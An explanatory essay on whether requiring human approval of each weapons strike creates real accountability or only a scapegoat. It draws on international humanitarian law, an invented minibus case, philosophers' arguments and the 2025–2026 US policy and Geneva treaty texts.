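# Whether Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Weapons Create Accountability or Scapegoats

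## Human approval of lethal force and the dispute over what it achieves

A human-in-the-loop requirement for weapons is a rule that a person must approve each attack before a machine carries it out. Many governments, armed forces and campaign groups support such a rule, or a looser one that people must keep control over attacks, because sensors and software can now find targets and fire on them with little human help. Supporters argue that a person may notice what the software missed, and that someone should answer for an attack that kills the wrong people, since a weapon cannot be held responsible. Critics doubt that approval achieves this, arguing that an approver who is rushed and has little information controls almost nothing and mainly gives everyone else a person to blame.

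Governments discuss these weapons chiefly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The chair of a group of government experts told a United Nations (2026) meeting that the group had adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The treaty's members met in November and did not agree to negotiate binding rules. Instead, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported, they gave the experts two more years. The experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form any new instrument should take.

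### From detection to strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on choosing and attacking targets, divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call such a sequence the kill chain.

Suppose a lorry is on a road behind a front line. In the find step, a drone's camera or another sensor detects a possible target. In the fix step, analysts point more sensors at the lorry, establish what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Then they track it, and if they lose it they will probably have to fix it again. The decision to attack comes in the target step. Staff check that the lorry meets the commander's criteria, and that the law and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) permit the attack. They estimate the harm to people and property nearby and select a weapon,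 and someone with the authority approves the attack. In the engage step, a crew receives the order and fires. Checks on the lorry's identity continue until the engagement ends, in case something changes. In the last step, staff assess what the weapon did.

Strictly, an engagement is a single attack on a target, from the decision to fire to the effect. It therefore begins during the target step, after much of what shapes it has happened.

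Humans can approve an attack at more than one point in this sequence. When staff plan targets in advance, a senior commander approves a list of them before the mission, and the people who carry out the attack confirm that the earlier decision still holds. When a target turns up unexpectedly, approval has to happen during the target step, under time pressure. Even after that, someone may be able to call the attack off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the target step can be slow because staff must satisfy so many requirements. They also describe an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons and goes from detection to strike with a much shorter approval process.

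An approver is the person who must consent before a weapon attacks a particular target. The term "human approval" sometimes refers to this person's consent and sometimes to that of a commander who signed a target list the week before. An argument about one may not apply to the other.

### Weapons that select and software that advises

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), such a weapon compares sensor readings, such as heat, shape or movement, with a stored target profile and strikes when they match. This does not require artificial intelligence, and even a landmine meets the definition. The person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will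 not know, which object will trigger it, or precisely when and where.

Government negotiators have arrived at similar wording. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' provisional *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under that text, a system still counts as autonomous even if a human has set the parameters of its targets.

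A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or attacks to a human, who formally decides. Some systems only filter intelligence or forecast where enemy troops will move. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a human believes the output and acts on it. Preventing that harm then depends on whether the human can challenge the output, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a "passive approver".

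Both sorts of system have been used this year. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to help generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia. Human operators sent the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

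American commanders use the same distinction to reassure the public. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes the contrast between AI "supporting" the kill chain and AI "controlling" it. In practice, the same weapon can fall on either side, depending on how its crew uses it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

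Three common phrases describe the degree of human control over a weapon. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack; with a human *on the loop*, a person watches and can stop an attack; with humans *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories.

### What the law asks of an approver

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. The ICRC insists that it binds only people, so machines may perform technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. An approver therefore has three duties to apply. Their main treaty source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also regards them as customary law, which binds states that never joined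 the Protocol.

The duty of *distinction* is to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry borrowed by an army to move soldiers is one only during that use, so its status can change within an hour. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian, and it makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

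The duty of *proportionality* prohibits launching an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the rule depends on expectations, civilian deaths beyond what anyone could reasonably have foreseen do not by themselves make an attack disproportionate, and an attack may have been unlawful to launch even if it harmed nobody.

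The duty of *precaution* is the most practical of the three. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A round-table contribution published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) adds two points relevant to approvers. The duty normally continues until the attack takes place, and sometimes during it, and it falls on whoever has both the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given rank, but the speaker saw no reason to read the Protocol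 that way.

People must make these judgments on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A mistaken killing of civilians is therefore not automatically a breach of the law, and whether it is one depends largely on what the approver could have found out.

### An invented case: the minibus

Suppose an approver sits in a strike cell, a small team that directs attacks from a control room. A decision-support system marks a vehicle on screen and recommends an attack. The approver has 20 seconds to decide and approves the attack. A missile destroys the vehicle, which turns out to be a civilian minibus, and kills the passengers.

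The case is invented. Of the six steps, the software has done most of the finding and fixing, and the approver arrives at the target step with a recommendation already on the screen. The approver has 20 seconds to meet all three legal duties, which means judging whether the minibus is a military vehicle or in military use at that moment, who else is near it and whether the strike is worth the harm to them, and whether another sensor could take a look or the strike could wait. The case leaves much open, including how clear the picture was, who settled on 20 seconds, whether the approver could ask for more time, and what happens in that unit to approvers who often refuse. People who disagree about the minibus are often making different assumptions about these details.

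The figure of 20 seconds has a real parallel. Kenneth Roth's opinion column *AI weapons systems are already here* quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who approved targets in Gaza selected by a system called Lavender. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each, approved dozens a day, and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is a secondhand account from one unnamed officer, and it concerns individual people whom the system linked to Hamas through their phones, so it does not show how common such approvals are. The misidentified vehicle is also a familiar worry. Aviv Bar Zohar's Ukrainian-language article *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється?* ("Who answers when an autonomous drone errs?") warns that one classification error could turn a civilian vehicle, perhaps even a school bus, into a target.

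### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the minibus?" is at least six questions.

*Causal responsibility* concerns who or what contributed to the deaths. The approver's click, the software's wrong label, the crew's launch, and whoever supplied the data behind the label all contributed. This does not imply fault, since cloud over the road may also have been a cause.

*Moral responsibility* is about who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew and could control. An approver who saw children at the windows and approved anyway deserves a great deal of blame, while one whose screen showed a grey rectangle labelled "hostile" may deserve little, or may deserve some for not asking for a better picture.

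*Criminal liability* means being open to punishment by a court, as distinct from having a legal duty to pay compensation. A prosecutor would have to prove that the approver committed a particular crime. For serious crimes, that ordinarily includes proving a guilty state of mind, so an honest mistake about the minibus may not lead to a conviction.

*Accountability* is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A person can be accountable without being guilty. For example, a commander who has to tell an inquiry why approvers got 20 seconds to decide is accountable, even if the inquiry accepts the explanation and finds the commander blameless.

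Under *state responsibility*, the country owes reparation if its forces broke international law when they hit the minibus, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual.

*Public blame* is the blame that newspapers, politicians and neighbours assign, with no hearing or proof required. Newspapers may name the approver by the next morning.

Each of these can also fall on people outside the strike cell. Bar Zohar lists the soldier who launched the weapon, the commander who approved the mission, the developers, the manufacturer, and state bodies and regulators, and says investigators should ask who approved the weapon's use and what its maker knew about its weaknesses.

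### Three possible outcomes

Supporters of mandatory approval expect it to ensure that a person is responsible for each strike. They argue that because somebody had to approve the strike on the minibus, others can examine that person's decision, and "the machine did it" is no excuse. On this view, approval prevents a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Military officials often make similar claims. In March 2026, Defence Industry Europe reported that Cooper, a US commander, said AI had greatly shortened analysis that used to take hours or days, while humans remained responsible for the final decision to use force.

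Critics expect human approval to give people someone to blame. The person who approves the minibus strike did not design the software, choose the time limit or gather the intelligence, but is the last person to act before the missile is fired and the easiest to name. A scapegoat is someone blamed beyond their share of control, knowledge or fault, in a way that shields someone else. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the version that involves machines. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it.

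It may also be that nobody is held accountable. The approver can say they relied on the software, the developer can say a human had the final say, the commander can say they followed the procedure, and the government can call the deaths a tragic but lawful mistake. This can happen with or without mandatory approval. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) fears a similar outcome for weapons that strike without any approver, because international law governs human decisions, and wants new rules that reach beyond individual human intent.

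More than one of these outcomes can follow the same strike. A court might acquit the approver and no one else might stand trial, while newspapers keep naming the approver as the person who killed the passengers.

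## Who answers for a strike in, on and out of the loop

Some weapons already attack without a human approving each strike, so there is no approver to blame when one hits the wrong target. Someone still has to answer for the strike, and who that is depends on what the last human in the sequence decided and what that person could have known at the time.

A common starting point is *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on "killer robots". It sorts robotic weapons into three categories. In-the-loop weapons need a human command, on-the-loop weapons have an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons select targets and use force without any human input or interaction.

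No weapon fits the out-of-the-loop definition taken literally, because somebody always switches the weapon on and gives it a description of what to attack. Later writers use the term in the narrower sense, for weapons that nobody can control after activation. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) reserves the word "autonomous" for these weapons, and Wood (2026) calls them "off the loop".

### Why the categories blur

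Like Patriot, with its manual and auto-fire modes, some other weapons change category when their crews change a setting. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, works on the loop in its Auto-Special mode, where it selects targets and fires by itself but the crew can stop it. Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a defined area looking for enemy radars, can attack without supervision or a communications link in at least one of its settings. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Erich Riesen's essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes both systems this way. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing on its border with the North in 2010, could not fire without a human command, but Human Rights Watch cites an engineering journal's report that it also had an automatic mode. Miller therefore separates what a weapon's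 design allows from how its crew is using it.

Speed further blurs the line between approving a strike and vetoing one. C-RAM is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, a human certifies each target, which sounds like approval, but P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, describes the same human as having half a second to veto. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome must give the command to fire, but must do so almost at once. With so little time, a person has about the same chance to judge whether approving or vetoing, which is hardly any. The main difference is that if the person freezes, the attack goes ahead unless it needed approval.

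Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is too limited to matter. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* makes a similar point about C-RAM and its naval relative Phalanx, which fires unless someone hits an abort button. The button makes real control possible, but the people watching may be dead, distracted or overwhelmed with data.

Governments and philosophers also use the labels differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the 2012 US military directive included human-supervised weapons in its definition of "autonomous weapon system". Two people can therefore agree to ban autonomous weapons but disagree about whether the ban covers Aegis in Auto-Special mode.

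### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has a finer scale, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machinery. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software picks one target and a human must approve the attack.
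4. Software picks the target and a human has limited time to veto.
5. Software picks the target and attacks with no human involved.

"Human in the loop" covers three arrangements that Sharkey judges very differently. In his ideal, a human deliberates before the attack, knows what is happening around the target and can call the attack off quickly. He could accept a human choosing from a list of targets if they really deliberate about the candidates, though he worries that a ranked list would draw people to the top entry. He rejects having a human approve a single target picked by software, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests and stop looking for contrary evidence. He also rejects the timed veto, in which the attack goes ahead unless someone objects in time, because it undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He cites the Patriot missile system as an example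 of what rapid vetoes lead to. It shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

Most people picture mandatory approval as a system recommending one target and a person pressing a button to approve it, an arrangement Sharkey calls unacceptable. His objection is psychological, and it would lose much of its force if approvers with enough time and a second source of information did reject bad recommendations. But approval under those conditions would be close to his own ideal.

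Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's scale, slightly modified, but propose "if-then" rules that vary the required level of human control. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part sets the level the law would require for that use. Such rules might let a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles subject only to a veto, but require far more human control before a strike on a vehicle on a public road.

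### The last human decision

The plausible person to answer changes with the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Example | Last human decision | What that person can know then | Who plausibly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Patriot in manual mode | To approve this attack | What the screen shows about this target, in the time allowed | The approver, and whoever set the time and supplied the picture |
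| On the loop | Aegis in Auto-Special mode | To stop the attack or let it run | At best, as much as an approver; at machine speed, almost nothing | The supervisor if there was time to judge; otherwise the commander who chose the mode |
| Out of the loop | Harpy, unsupervised | To launch, with a set area, duration and target type | The weapon's known limits and what is usually in the area, but not the particular target | The commander who set the parameters; the designer if the weapon did not work as its makers claimed |

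In the same minibus case with a human in the loop, the approver had the vehicle on screen for 20 seconds. An investigator can replay the recording and ask whether a reasonable person would have approved an attack based on what it showed.

With a human on the loop, the software marks the minibus, starts a 20-second countdown and fires at zero unless the supervisor aborts. The supervisor may see the same thing the approver saw, but any fault lies in failing to abort. If there was one countdown and a clear image of a minibus, the supervisor is in nearly the same position as the approver. If six countdowns overlapped, the investigator should question whoever made one supervisor responsible for all six.

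In an out-of-the-loop strike, a commander launches a loitering munition at six in the morning over ten kilometres of the road, set for two hours to attack anything that matches the profile of a troop carrier. The minibus comes along at 7:40, and no one on the commander's side sees it before the munition strikes. The commander did not know about the minibus and so cannot have misjudged it, but may well have misjudged the road. The relevant questions are whether buses use the road, how often the profile confuses a minibus with a troop carrier, and why the munition was set for two hours. The commander may have had a day to consider them, rather than 20 seconds, and a lawyer to consult. If the manufacturer's tests had shown frequent confusion and the manufacturer kept quiet about it, the manufacturer must answer for a good part of the strike.

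### Miller's case for keeping an override

Miller argues that governments should prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons but may accept some on-the-loop ones. He holds that machines cannot recognise moral considerations as such and can only follow measurable stand-ins that programmers choose, such as a rule to fire at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms if no other bipeds are close. Because deciding whether an attack is proportionate takes moral judgment, he argues, morally responsible people must be in control. He thinks armed forces should prefer an in-the-loop weapon where it would do the job.

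In Miller's account, responsibility is collective, but the members of a group still bear it. Suppose a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up video, the commander orders the strike and the operator fires. They act together towards an end they share, and each knows the others share it. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the rest, for the man's death. The commander's order does not excuse the operator. Armed forces can write such responsibilities into people's jobs in advance, and Miller thinks there could be grounds for holding a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates.

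Miller applies this to on-the-loop weapons in three situations. In the easiest one, the crew has the time and information to judge each engagement, and answers for overriding the weapon or failing to. In a mass air attack, nobody could judge each incoming aircraft, but the crew can prevent the whole defence from starting or stop it at any point afterwards, so the crew answers for that choice. The hard situation is a single fast attacker with civilians close by. A person could press the button but could not make an informed judgment first. Miller thinks deploying the weapon might still be justified if letting the attacker through would kill civilians on a massive scale. The commanders who jointly decided to deploy it then answer for the result.

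That last case makes his prohibition harder to justify. For that one shot the weapon is in effect out of the loop, and responsibility depends entirely on the decision to deploy it. If that is acceptable, the objection to out-of-the-loop weapons cannot be that nobody is responsible for their strikes. Miller seems to agree. In a policy note of the same year, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), he denies that unpredictable weapons create a moral responsibility gap, even if they create a legal one, because the politicians and commanders who knew or should have known the risks are responsible. His prohibition therefore has to rest on the lack of moral judgment at the moment of attack, and he relies largely on an earlier book for the details.

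An override is still worth having because a crew that sees its weapon make one terrible mistake can shut it down before it makes another, though this does more to limit the damage than to make anyone else responsible. Miller also finds it hard to see why anyone would leave an override out of a weapon when they could include it. But an override needs a working link, which an enemy will try to jam, and Harpy can operate without a link.

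The theory of joint action also fits a drone crew better than a supply chain. Miller says designers and manufacturers who knew of the danger share the responsibility. It is less clear that a contractor who labelled training images two years earlier was working toward the same goal as the people in the strike cell.

### Wood's case for doing without one

Nathan Wood, also a philosopher, agrees that humans must control weapons but denies that anyone has to watch the weapons fire. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people decide what the rules are. Wood thinks human control depends on being in the policy loop.

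An anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration might distinguish tanks from cars but not reliably from tractors or bulldozers. A competent commander who knows this will keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still in the field. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before an attack, or load a list of markings the weapon must never strike. Wood says a weapon used this way extends the commander's will. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander took that risk knowingly, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a house from which enemies are firing. Wood adds that requiring direct human control over every individual attack would rule out anti-missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

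The same reasoning makes Wood suspicious of decision-support systems. An approver who habitually defers to a recommendation has handed over the judgment and no longer makes a moral choice, even though a human formally decides every strike. On this view, the commander who launched at six in the morning could have been more in control than the approver who had 20 seconds to decide.

Wood's argument covers only people who understand the weapon, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes that states and armed forces act in good faith. It is meant only to answer the objection that nobody controls autonomous weapons, not to make a positive case for them. Assuming good faith is reasonable when asking whether control is possible, but less so when asking about accountability, because rules about who must answer are needed mostly for people who were careless or who lie about it afterwards.

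Wood's examples also favour his account. Tanks are military by nature, and sensors can identify them by their weight and engines. The radars Harpy targets are similar. But a minibus full of soldiers and one full of commuters may look identical to every sensor on board, and no setting chosen at six can distinguish them at 7:40. By Wood's standard, the commander should not have launched that weapon over that road while buses were running. The commander is clearly responsible, as Wood's account promises, but that does not help the passengers.

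### Looking up the chain of command and across the weapon's life

Some writers would stop focusing on the person at the button. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to work out how to do it. They would treat an autonomous machine as such a subordinate. Accountability would then attach to the military unit through its existing rules, whether or not one individual could override the machine. They insist that a chain of human decisions always leads to deployment, so responsibility cannot be missing. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who had in mind directives written in advance, like those patients leave about their medical care.

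Their worked example is an unarmed vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to report back before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the message fails to get through, and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves the detour once the notice arrives. That is sensible for an evacuation, but the equivalent for a weapon would be a strike outside its limits, with the commander deciding whether to endorse it after people were dead. The analogy is also weak because a machine, unlike a human subordinate, cannot face a court martial for exceeding orders. The responsibility that mission command normally shares with a subordinate therefore has to stay with the commander, and the scheme works only if the commander accepts that.

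Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* examines human judgment throughout a weapon's life. Developers exercise judgment when they choose training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders do so when they test the weapon and restrict its area, targets and hours. Operators do so when they guide, watch and stop it, though in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. The article therefore recommends that states specify who exercises judgment, where and when, instead of giving vague assurances of human control. Without that specification, describing control as distributed mainly helps people who want to shift blame to others.

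Riesen welcomes this spreading of responsibility. He argues that doubling the blame on one person more than doubles the harm to them, so sharing it is better, and that autonomous weapons would move it from young soldiers to commanders, companies and governments, where he thinks it belongs. He grants that diluted responsibility can make a drone pilot careless, but replies that it cannot affect a machine. It can still affect the people who decide how much testing to pay for.

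### Does responsibility move, or disappear?

Miller, Wood, Hepworth and colleagues, and Riesen all hold in some form that when no one approves a weapon's strikes, the people who built and deployed it are responsible. Human Rights Watch rejected this view in 2012, arguing that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody can punish a robot.

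Someone always decides to deploy the weapon, but this shows only that their decision helped cause the strike. To blame the commander, an investigator must also show that the commander knew, or should have known, how the weapon might go wrong, and could have narrowed its task or refused to use it. These conditions often hold, but not if the maker hid the test results, the weapon changed its own behaviour after launch, or superiors imposed the parameters. Even when they hold, proving them requires a record of who set which limits and what those people knew about the weapon.

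"Move" is also slightly the wrong word. In the original minibus case, somebody had already settled on 20 seconds, chosen the software and assigned an approver to work with it. That person was responsible all along, and is easier to notice when there is no approver to look at first.

The accusation does change. An approver is accused of failing to see that the target was a minibus, while the commander is accused of accepting too much risk on the road. The charge against the commander is harder to prove, and sometimes it will be false. Suppose the weapon was well tested, the road had been closed to civilians, and the commander had checked, but a lost bus drove onto the road anyway and was hit. Nobody is at fault, as can happen with an artillery shell. An approver with a clear image and time to look could have refused that strike, and would have been at fault for approving it. In such cases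 Human Rights Watch has a point, because removing the approver removes both a person who could have been responsible and the last chance for somebody to notice the bus.

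## What current rules and policies require of the human

Current rules do little to stop an armed force from removing the human who approves attacks. No treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons or regulates them comprehensively, as Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every attack, so a commander must have someone check each target if there is no other way to meet them. But a commander using an autonomous weapon against warships on an empty stretch of sea might meet them with nobody watching.

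The "human-in-the-loop requirement" comes mostly from officials' assurances and from procedures for particular weapons, such as Iron Dome. Written policies and diplomatic texts use vaguer phrases, and governments have argued for years over the wording.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires reviewers to check that the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a human has selected.

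The directive allows attacks that no human approves, since it subjects autonomous weapons to review instead of banning them, though readers often think it requires a human to approve each shot. It requires that weapons be designed to allow human judgment, but people can still fail to exercise that judgment. The judgment may also be a commander's choice of area and target type, made hours before the attack, as with the loitering munition launched at six in the morning.

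American officials have deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. According to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation in Geneva holds that the right level of human input varies with the weapon, the mission and even from one function to another within a single weapon. A gun defending against a drone attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

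Mako and Al-Thani read the directive a little more strictly than its central provision suggests. They write that, in practice, commanders and operators must remain able to understand the weapon, intervene and override it. That would put a human on the loop but would not require human approval, and the provision mentions neither override nor approval. They also describe an operator on a destroyer in the Red Sea who has to judge before authorising a munition to strike a suspected hostile vessel, but they offer this as one example of appropriate judgment, not as the minimum.

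A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests that current rules do not require a human to approve every attack. Anthropic, whose AI tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon resisted additional restrictions in the contract and held out for "any lawful use". If law or policy had already required human approval for every attack, Anthropic's condition would have restricted the Pentagon very little, though officials may also have disliked a supplier setting terms.

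### The doctrine of April 2026 and the memorandum of June

The directive covers which weapons the American armed forces may develop and use. A separate manual, *JP 3-60*, covers how they choose targets, and its 2018 edition describes the six steps from find to assess. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried their account.

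A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Initiates" is an odd word to base this on, because initiating an attack is different from approving one. In the strike cell, the software put the minibus on the screen and a human approved the strike, so one could say that the AI initiated it. But a person who only monitors is on the loop and approves nothing.

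The drafters forecast this change but do not order it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The drafters also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and they call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the manual does not contain. They are firmer that commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The human's role could therefore shrink from initiating to monitoring without changing who is formally responsible for the result.

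In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. Later news has been about how the Pentagon organises its unmanned forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with dates for setting up a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems, which should begin operating by October 2027. Its mission, according to the memo, is to build up unmanned forces quickly and affordably. Vincent's article does not mention human judgment or the directive.

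### From the December draft to the September text

The Geneva negotiators, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), came closer to spelling out what the human must do. Under the main clause on the human role in their draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law.

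The draft then lists measures by which states should ensure this. A human should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may carry out. The weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission parameters. Either someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The list does not include human approval of each attack, and the limit on the number of attacks implies that the weapon may carry out some autonomously.

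The chair circulated a longer draft in July 2026, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed as a strong enough basis for a treaty. The ICRC particularly wanted to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and a new clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also wanted to restore a rule, which negotiators had dropped, limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Without that rule, for example, a weapon could strike a civilian bus that an army had borrowed for its soldiers but had since returned to ordinary use.

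The Group adopted its final text on 4 September after a week of cuts. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a UN transcript. The table compares the December draft with accounts of the adopted text from Human Rights Watch and the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch.

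| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair describes a requirement of "control and human judgment"; neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentions "context-appropriate" |
| Law covered | International law, especially humanitarian law | Only humanitarian law (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed (Human Rights Watch) |
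| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed (Human Rights Watch) |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities, limits and effects "are understood" | Its use and expected effects "can be understood" (chair) |
| Automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate it as much as possible | Neither account mentions it |
| Responsibility | States and individuals stay responsible; responsibility cannot pass to machines | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain (chair) |

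The small change from "are understood" to "can be understood" bears directly on blame. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained the change on 3 September by saying that understanding is difficult to ensure, which is true. But if a state must ensure that people understand a weapon, it has failed if its approver did not know how often the software confuses minibuses with troop carriers. If the information only has to be understandable, the state can reply that the figures were in the manual.

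The new word order may matter too. Turkey's delegate also spoke of "control and human judgment" on the last day. If that is the adopted wording, a government could argue that only the judgment has to be human and that a software limit on the weapon's area of operation counts as control. But Human Rights Watch summarises the clause as requiring "human control and judgment", so this reading is uncertain.

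Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The December clause on it was one sentence and gave no detail on how to prevent it. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate was still welcoming safeguards on "reliability and bias" in the revised draft. Human Rights Watch reports that the references to reliability were later removed.

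The principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines has been much less contentious, probably because it commits nobody to much. It rules out blaming the machine but doesn't settle which human is responsible. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause but added that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

The duty to investigate may have been weakened more. The December draft ended by requiring states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents and acting on them. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He probably meant this one. Internal investigators would normally be the people who find out who chose the 20 seconds.

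### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted text applies to weapons according to what they can do. On the last day, the chair recorded that a weapon's intended purpose and main function do not matter if it can select and attack targets by itself, a United Nations transcript shows. On that reading, the text would probably cover a Patriot battery even while its crew kept it in manual mode.

He also explained how the text treats a "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, the weapon may fall outside the definition even though it chooses among the vehicles in that formation. If they have only named a category and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the definition covers the weapon. It therefore covers the munition launched at six to look for anything resembling a troop carrier.

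The most detailed international text on human control probably does not cover the strike cell, including the approver who had 20 seconds. The cell's software only recommends targets, so the case involves no autonomous weapon unless the missile system could also attack by itself. The ordinary duties of humanitarian law still apply to the approver.

### What the states wanted

The Group's text is not binding, and several governments acted to keep it from being read as law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. In its view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. Turkey also wanted it on record that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has. That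 matters for Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I.

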